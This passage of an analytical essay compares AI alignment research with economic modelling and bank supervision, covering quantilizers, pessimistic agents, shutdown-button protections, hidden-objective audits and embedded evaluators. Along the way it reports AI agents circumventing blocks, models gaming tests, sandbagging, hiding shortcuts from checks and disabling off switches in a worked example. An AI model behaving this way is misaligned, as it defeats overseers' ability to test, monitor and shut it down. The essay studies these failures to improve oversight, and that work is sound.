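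Brunnermeier thinks AI agents don't fit the standard theory at all. An employer usually doesn't know how hard a worker is trying but can understand what an audit finds. An AI agent's decision-making is also hidden, which makes audits harder to interpret, and its explanations of its own behaviour may be unreliable. This is a good reason not to assume that all the old results apply to AI agents, though the difference between agents and workers will shrink if interpretability research succeeds.

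### Models that warn and models that reassure

The macroeconomic models of 2007 failed because they left out a danger. Many of alignment's best-known idealizations, such as the coherence arguments and the theorems about power-seeking, instead imply that AI systems may be dangerous, so if they are wrong, the likely error is a false alarm. Anyone who uses the 2008 crisis as an argument against these models has to address this difference.

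Other alignment models are reassuring, including the off-switch game and the proofs about debate and about competing AI providers. These resemble the pre-crisis economic models more closely. If one of them leaves out the way a real system fails, people who rely on it may drop other precautions.

The two kinds of error have different costs. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a disaster that has probability p and would cost L. It is worth taking if

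p × L > C

Suppose, for illustration, that C is 10 and L is 1,000. The precaution is then worthwhile if the disaster is more than 1 percent likely. People who wrongly believe a warning waste 10, but they may lose 1,000 if they wrongly believe a reassurance, so a reassuring model needs much stronger support. Suppose also that there is only a 5 percent chance that a certain idealized agent is a good guide to real AI systems, but that if it is, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. That alone makes the disaster at least 2.5 percent likely, so the precaution is still worthwhile, and showing that the model is probably wrong isn't enough to dismiss its warning.

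This argument has limits, though. Without them, anyone could justify any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster. If the loss were 10 million instead of 1,000, the precaution would be worthwhile at odds of one in a million, and nobody can estimate odds that small from an idealized model. Some proposed precautions, such as stopping AI development for decades, would also be very expensive.

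A precaution may also guard against the wrong thing. The agents in the 2026 incidents, for example, seem to have been reckless in pursuing assigned tasks, and a company that had prepared only for an AI with secret goals of its own could have missed that. If the precaution in the earlier example prevented only a tenth of the possible disasters, it would be worth taking only if the disaster were more than 10 percent likely.

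A warning about one danger can reassure people about others. For example, a developer that tests a model for signs of a hidden long-term plan and finds none may conclude that the model is safe.

### Experiments that economists cannot run

Economists cannot rerun 2008 with a rescue for Lehman Brothers, so they must rely on models and on comparisons between countries or periods. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Modern macroeconomic models as tools for economic policy*, Narayana Kocherlakota explained that macroeconomists leave things out mostly because of conceptual and computational limits on what they can model.

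Alignment researchers have a large advantage over economists here because they can run the real system thousands of times. After Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during AISI's exercise, Järviniemi and colleagues rebuilt the situation in simulation, asked the model questions about it, and tried other companies' models. peralice isolated the effect of a single sentence. An economist who wanted to know how a sentence from a central bank affects spending would have to separate its effect from that of everything else that happened that week.

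This advantage weakens the case for using idealized agents to predict what current systems will do. To find out whether a model will resist being switched off in a particular situation, it is usually better to create that situation than to derive the answer from a theorem. But the experiment may not have external validity either, and evaluation awareness is making this worse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model reasons that the scenario isn't real. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, since the model may be behaving well only because it has recognized the test.

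Results about AI models also go out of date quickly. peralice published a post reporting that models often don't stop cheating when it is obvious that they are being tested. Four days later, Fable 5.2 came out and the finding no longer held. Households change too, but the entire population isn't replaced before economists finish writing up their results.

### Agents that somebody builds

AI developers could make an idealization true through how they train their agents, whereas economists can't redesign households to fit their models. Smart and colleagues ask whether it is surprising that language models' choices increasingly fit utility theory, given that developers train them with methods based on it. If training is the reason, AI systems may become more like expected-utility maximizers even if the coherence arguments are wrong.

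The same freedom could help with safety. Developers can try to build a system that satisfies the assumptions of a safety proof, for example by training an agent to have no preference about when it is shut down. A false assumption is then a weaker objection to the proof, because developers may be able to make it true. Economists have much less room to do this, though governments can change the rules for banks and households.

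However, training often produces something other than what the developer wanted. Brunnermeier gives the example of a trading system trained to maximize risk-adjusted returns on data from decades of falling interest rates. Long-term bonds gain value when rates fall, so the system might simply learn to hold them. This would look like success throughout training, and the mistake would show only when rates rose. Anthropic's attempt to make Claude behave the same way whether or not it is being tested is a real example of the gap between what a developer intends and what training produces.

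A developer therefore needs a way to check that an assumption has become true, and must not train directly on that check. Otherwise the system may learn to pass the check even though the assumption is still false, as Google's system did when it learned to mention fewer of its shortcuts.

### Systems that do not exist yet

Economists had past banking crises to study, even if they mostly neglected them, but alignment researchers have no such record for AI systems far more capable than today's. Some of the most important idealizations are about those systems, and tests on current models can't settle whether these idealizations apply. Data from weaker systems may mislead in the same way as data from calm economic years, because a system that can't get around its safeguards provides little evidence about one that can.

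Alignment researchers can at least check shorter-term forecasts unusually fast. In May 2026, AISI argued that the foundations of human oversight of AI were likely to erode unless somebody intervened. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) compared that forecast with tests of newer models and reported that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected. That evidence took seven months to arrive, whereas macroeconomists may wait decades for another financial crisis. But the forecast was about the next few models, and being right about those is only weak evidence that the same researchers would be right about a superintelligence.

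For the longer term, researchers have to rely on theory and analogies. Carlier and Davidson report that Hanson advised them to look for past situations that were strange in similar ways. They suggested studying rulers killed by their own guards, which they thought a closer match than most of the cases economists model. Like the humans in these scenarios, those rulers depended on agents who could overpower them. But the guards were human, so the rulers had a much better chance of guessing what their guards wanted.

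## Which of the economists' safeguards can alignment research use?

Economists' safeguards against wrong models all have counterparts in alignment research, but some are much more developed than others. Worst-case planning exists mostly as theorems, while outside examiners already work in the offices of two AI companies.

### Planning for the worst case

A maximizer searches for the action that scores best by its own measure of success. If that measure is slightly wrong, it tends to choose the actions that the measure overrates most. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed a milder alternative, the *quantilizer*. It takes ordinary actions, such as those a human might take in the same situation, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the best fraction q.

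If q is 0.1, the quantilizer picks from a tenth of the ordinary probability, so no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was before. For any kind of harm, therefore,

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary behaviour

If the expected harm of ordinary behaviour is 0.001, the expected harm of the quantilizer is at most 0.01. It reaches 0.01 only if all the harm comes from the top-ranked tenth, as it might if the most profitable trades were also the fraudulent ones. The limit holds even if designers don't know what the harm is. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit on every possible harm achieves a higher expected utility. The quantilizer therefore solves a worst-case problem much like the one in robust control, except that the imaginary opponent chooses the harm.

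Developers already use something similar. In *best-of-n sampling*, a model writes n answers and a scoring program picks one. The program can't pick an answer the model didn't write, so with ten samples no answer becomes more than ten times as likely as it would be with one.

The usual way to train on human feedback has a weaker limit. It rewards high scores but penalizes the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself, and if training worked perfectly the result would be

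π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β)

where π₀(a) is the earlier version's probability of giving answer a, r(a) is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. This is the formula for the opponent in robust control with the sign reversed, because the model shifts probability towards high scores and the opponent shifts it towards low utility. Nothing caps the multiplication. Suppose that all ordinary answers score 0, and that one bad answer, with a probability of one in a million, scores 20β by mistake. The exponential of 20 is about 485 million, so a perfectly trained model would give the bad answer 99.8 percent of the time. A quantilizer with a q of 0.1 would give it at most once in 100,000 times. (Real training stops well short of the perfect result, which helps.)

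The quantilizer's guarantee is strong only when its goals are modest. If only one human attempt in a billion would produce a particular cure, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to find it reliably, and the limit on harm is then a billion times the ordinary level. The guarantee also weakens over many decisions. Ten separate choices with a q of 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions 10 billion times as likely, which matters if harm comes from a series of normal-looking steps, as in a break-in. Choosing a whole plan at once keeps the factor at ten, but the designer then needs a supply of ordinary plans.

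Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter described a *pessimistic agent* in 2020. It considers the most plausible world models that together cover a chosen share of its beliefs, and picks the policy with the best worst-case performance across them. It can also hand decisions to a mentor, such as a human. Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause a kind of event that has not happened before, even if its designers can't say which events worry them. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor while consulting the mentor less and less.

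Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent gives three world models probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent, and that deleting some files is worth 10, 8 and −100 under them. Asking first is worth 5. If the agent covers 95 percent of its beliefs, it considers only the first two models, values deletion at 8, the lower of their two values, and deletes the files. If it covers 99.5 percent, it includes the third model and asks. The agent's behavior depends heavily on this percentage, and, as with θ in robust control, the theory doesn't supply its value. The proof also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models and that the agent has unlimited computing power.

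*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, is meant for agents whose models do not include the true world. A hypothesis here doesn't have to describe the world completely. It can consist of a partial claim, such as "this command is harmless at least 90 percent of the time", and the agent then considers every probability distribution that agrees with the claim. It values an act by the worst average in the set H:

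value(a) = min over P in H of E_P[U | a]

If a harmless command is worth 10 and the worst possible outcome is −100, the agent values the command at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so it asks instead. If the worst possible outcome is −30, the agent values the command at 6 and runs it.

Robust control can't guard against an outcome that the trusted model leaves out. The infra-Bayesian agent can if its hypothesis allows for such outcomes, but someone has to decide how much it should allow for. If the hypothesis sets no limit on the possible loss, the worst case is infinitely bad for every act with an unknown element, including asking, and the theory gives no recommendation. Kosoy and others have proved that such agents can learn in simple problems with repeated choices, but these are much simpler than the problems a language model handles.

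Excess caution is a smaller problem for some AI systems than for central banks, because a central bank has to set some interest rate, while an AI agent can often stop and ask. Worst-case planning looks most useful when asking takes little time or effort, for example before an agent deletes files. It is less useful in an emergency, when delay also does harm.

### One proposal, several kinds of agent

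Levin and colleagues tested each interest-rate rule in five models of the economy. Alignment theorists could likewise test a safety proposal in several models of the AI, but they more often prove that it works for one kind of agent and then argue over whether real systems are that kind of agent.

Bellot and colleagues do part of what this test requires. They ask which actions an observer can rule out under every set of beliefs that fits an AI's past behaviour. In their medical example, a second drug fixes patients' blood pressure at some level z, and the AI knows how often each treatment worked in training. An observer can be sure that the AI won't choose treatment 0 if

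P(z and success | treatment 1) + P(z and failure | treatment 0) − 1 > 0

The left side is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1, or −0.4, so the observer can't rule out treatment 0. The same calculation for treatment 1 gives −0.8. The AI might therefore believe that treatment 1 is better by as much as 80 percentage points or worse by as much as 40.

The two probabilities can add up to more than 1 only if z was present in more than half of the training cases for at least one treatment, and a real chance to escape control would be far rarer than that. The method also varies only the AI's beliefs, and the AI always picks the action it thinks is best.

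A fuller test would vary the kind of agent. As an invented example, suppose an AI finishes 10 tasks in a full day, or 4 if someone presses its off button at noon, which is as likely as not. Disabling the button takes as long as one task. Consider three agents:

- A utility maximizer counts finished tasks. Leaving the button alone is worth 7 on average and disabling it is worth 9.
- An agent with incomplete preferences wants more tasks in a day of a given length but has no preference between a short day and a full one.
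- An erratic system pays no attention to any of this. It has 100 chances a day to disable the button by mistake, and does so 1 percent of the time.

The designer considers three protections. The first is a bonus worth 6 tasks if the AI is shut down at noon. The second is a default rule, under which the AI changes its situation only for something it strictly prefers. The third is a second lock on the button. Opening it takes the time of one more task, and the erratic system does so by mistake only 1 percent of the time.

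| | Utility maximizer | Incomplete preferences | Erratic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Disables the button | Might do either | 63% chance of disabling it |
| Bonus | Leaves it alone | Might do either | 63% |
| Default rule | Disables it | Leaves it alone | 63% |
| Second lock | Disables it | Might do either | 1% |
| All three | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | 1% |

With these numbers, each protection works for exactly one agent, which is tidier than a real test would be. But the table shows why comparing the agents can be more useful than arguing about which one is the right model. The protections also support each other. With the bonus alone, the maximizer disables the button once it expects to finish more than 12 tasks in a full day. Adding the second lock raises that threshold to 14.

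The list needs at least one more agent, because none of these three behaves much like the agents in the incidents of 2026. Those agents pursued an assigned task and looked for ways around whatever blocked it. Once such an agent has decided to open the first lock, it will probably try the second, so opening both does not require two unrelated slips.

### Audits with a planted flaw

Alignment researchers can deliberately train a flaw into a model to test whether auditors find it, whereas bank regulators can't secretly damage a bank to check their stress test. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Anthropic published in 2025. They trained a model to exploit supposed quirks in the programs that score answers during training, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Four teams who didn't know what the flaw was then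 investigated the model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

With only four attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 percent. Later in 2025, Anthropic had AI agents audit the same model. A single agent found the flaw in 13 percent of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent.

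Success rates like these let a developer estimate how reassuring a clean audit is. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of a serious flaw and the audit never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 6 percent if the audit finds such flaws 75 percent of the time, but only to about 18 percent if it finds them 13 percent of the time. OFHEO never had a comparable figure for its test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

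However, the success rate for planted flaws may not apply to natural ones. Marks and colleagues instilled the flaw partly with documents that described it, and auditors with the training data could search for those documents. The training data might not describe a flaw that nobody intended. Somebody also had to think of the planted flaw, just as somebody has to think of the scenario in a bank's stress test.

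Auditors do worse when the model hides something more actively. In another exercise in 2025, one group at the UK's AI Security Institute prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in tests, and a second group could not reliably identify which ones. Models that recognize tests create the same difficulty outside such exercises, so Brunnermeier thinks passing a test before release may offer weaker assurance about what an AI system will do afterwards.

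The timing of an audit matters too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. They also miss risks from a company's internal use of a model, and risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. OFHEO's test had a similar gap, since it left out any new business Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would take on.

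### Independent challenge

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to work inside AI companies for this reason. These evaluators would also need clear claims to examine. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complained that AI companies don't make structured, standardized safety claims that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught their models to do well on those tests.

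A safety case is a partial remedy because it records its assumptions, so that critics can attack them one at a time. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research examine four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from the company's announcement. In plain language, they are:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
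- Tough tests do not bring out attempts at subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
- The reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

Writing the claims down shows how much depends on the last one. If a model can plan subversion without leaving readable reasoning, a clean record of internal use is much weaker evidence. The claim about tests also assumes that models don't behave better when they suspect they are being tested. The four claims are therefore not four independent reasons for confidence.

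The comparison with banking comes from Anthropic. In a September 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access", and cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as a precedent. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun receiving this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the team's arrangement to that of resident bank examiners.

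OpenAI followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four partners: Apollo Research, METR, the interpretability company Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe their own terms, which differ from METR's at Anthropic:

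| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, including their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests |
| Company's power over the report | No veto. Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories and decides what belongs in them | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
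| What the evaluator can disclose about limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report a refusal to confirm. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx thinks these conversations matter because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators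 have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mowshowitz welcomes the scheme but argues that it does not fulfil Altman's promise.

METR's work at Anthropic is the first evidence of what better access achieves. For a review in 2025, METR relied on internal documents, written answers and interviews that Anthropic supplied. By November 2026, it had much more access for judging how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help competitors move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement,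 because METR has less reason to reassure them, but other researchers still can't check the reasoning. OFHEO had the opposite problem. It published every equation, so the companies could see exactly what its test would miss.

The loss of the veto over publication may matter more than the record suggests. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's account of misalignment for METR. Anthropic could still have stopped publication, but it allowed the review to appear and redacted nothing. However, outsiders see only the reviews that a company doesn't veto, so a clean record under a veto is weak evidence that the company tolerates criticism.

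US bank regulators wrote in 2011 that people who check a model need the right incentives, competence and influence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. However, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

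METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to sabotage oversight, but is right that the evaluators lack the authority of bank examiners, whom a bank can't send home. Legal authority would not be enough on its own, since OFHEO had it and was too weak to use it. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

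Competence is hard to judge from outside. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare. An evaluator who tests only the model may also miss the effect of the surrounding software, which can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

### Predictions that could fail

A company that sets a threshold in advance gives its critics something definite to check. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Two well-informed organizations could still disagree about whether the models had crossed it, so a threshold also has to be measurable.

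Alignment theorists have said less often than economists what evidence would count against their models. Omohundro predicted that advanced AI systems would protect themselves and gather resources unless somebody counteracted these tendencies. If a system accepts shutdown, a defender of the prediction can say that training counteracted its tendency to protect itself.

The best-known scored forecast by alignment theorists was about how quickly AI would improve. In 2021 Paul Christiano gave AI an 8 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The result modestly favours Yudkowsky's view, but it is not evidence about whether capable systems behave like maximizers.

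Theorists could score their models of agents in the same way. Krakovna and Kramár's assumptions gave a 96 percent chance of avoiding shutdown in the earlier example with 30 other outcomes. Suppose a theorist predicts 96 percent for each of 20 new test situations, while a rival with no theory repeats the previous model's rate of 20 percent. The new model then avoids shutdown in 5 of the 20. A common measure, the *Brier score*, is

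(forecast probability − outcome)²

averaged over all the cases, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The theorist scores 0.69 and the rival 0.19, so in this invented case the theory does much worse than simply assuming that nothing will change.

Economists learned from Edge and Gürkaynak to insist on comparing forecasts with a simple one like this, since a forecast can look good just because little happened. In AI, the simple forecast is often easy to beat. For example, anyone who expected Fable 5.2 to cheat as often as Fable 5.1 when told about the test would have predicted a rate of 53 percent, but the actual rate was 7 percent.

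Theorists can object that their models describe far more capable systems than the ones available for testing. The objection is reasonable if they say in advance how capable a system must be for their predictions to apply, for example by naming the length of task it can complete on its own. Otherwise, whenever a system behaves well, they can say that the prediction applies to the next one.
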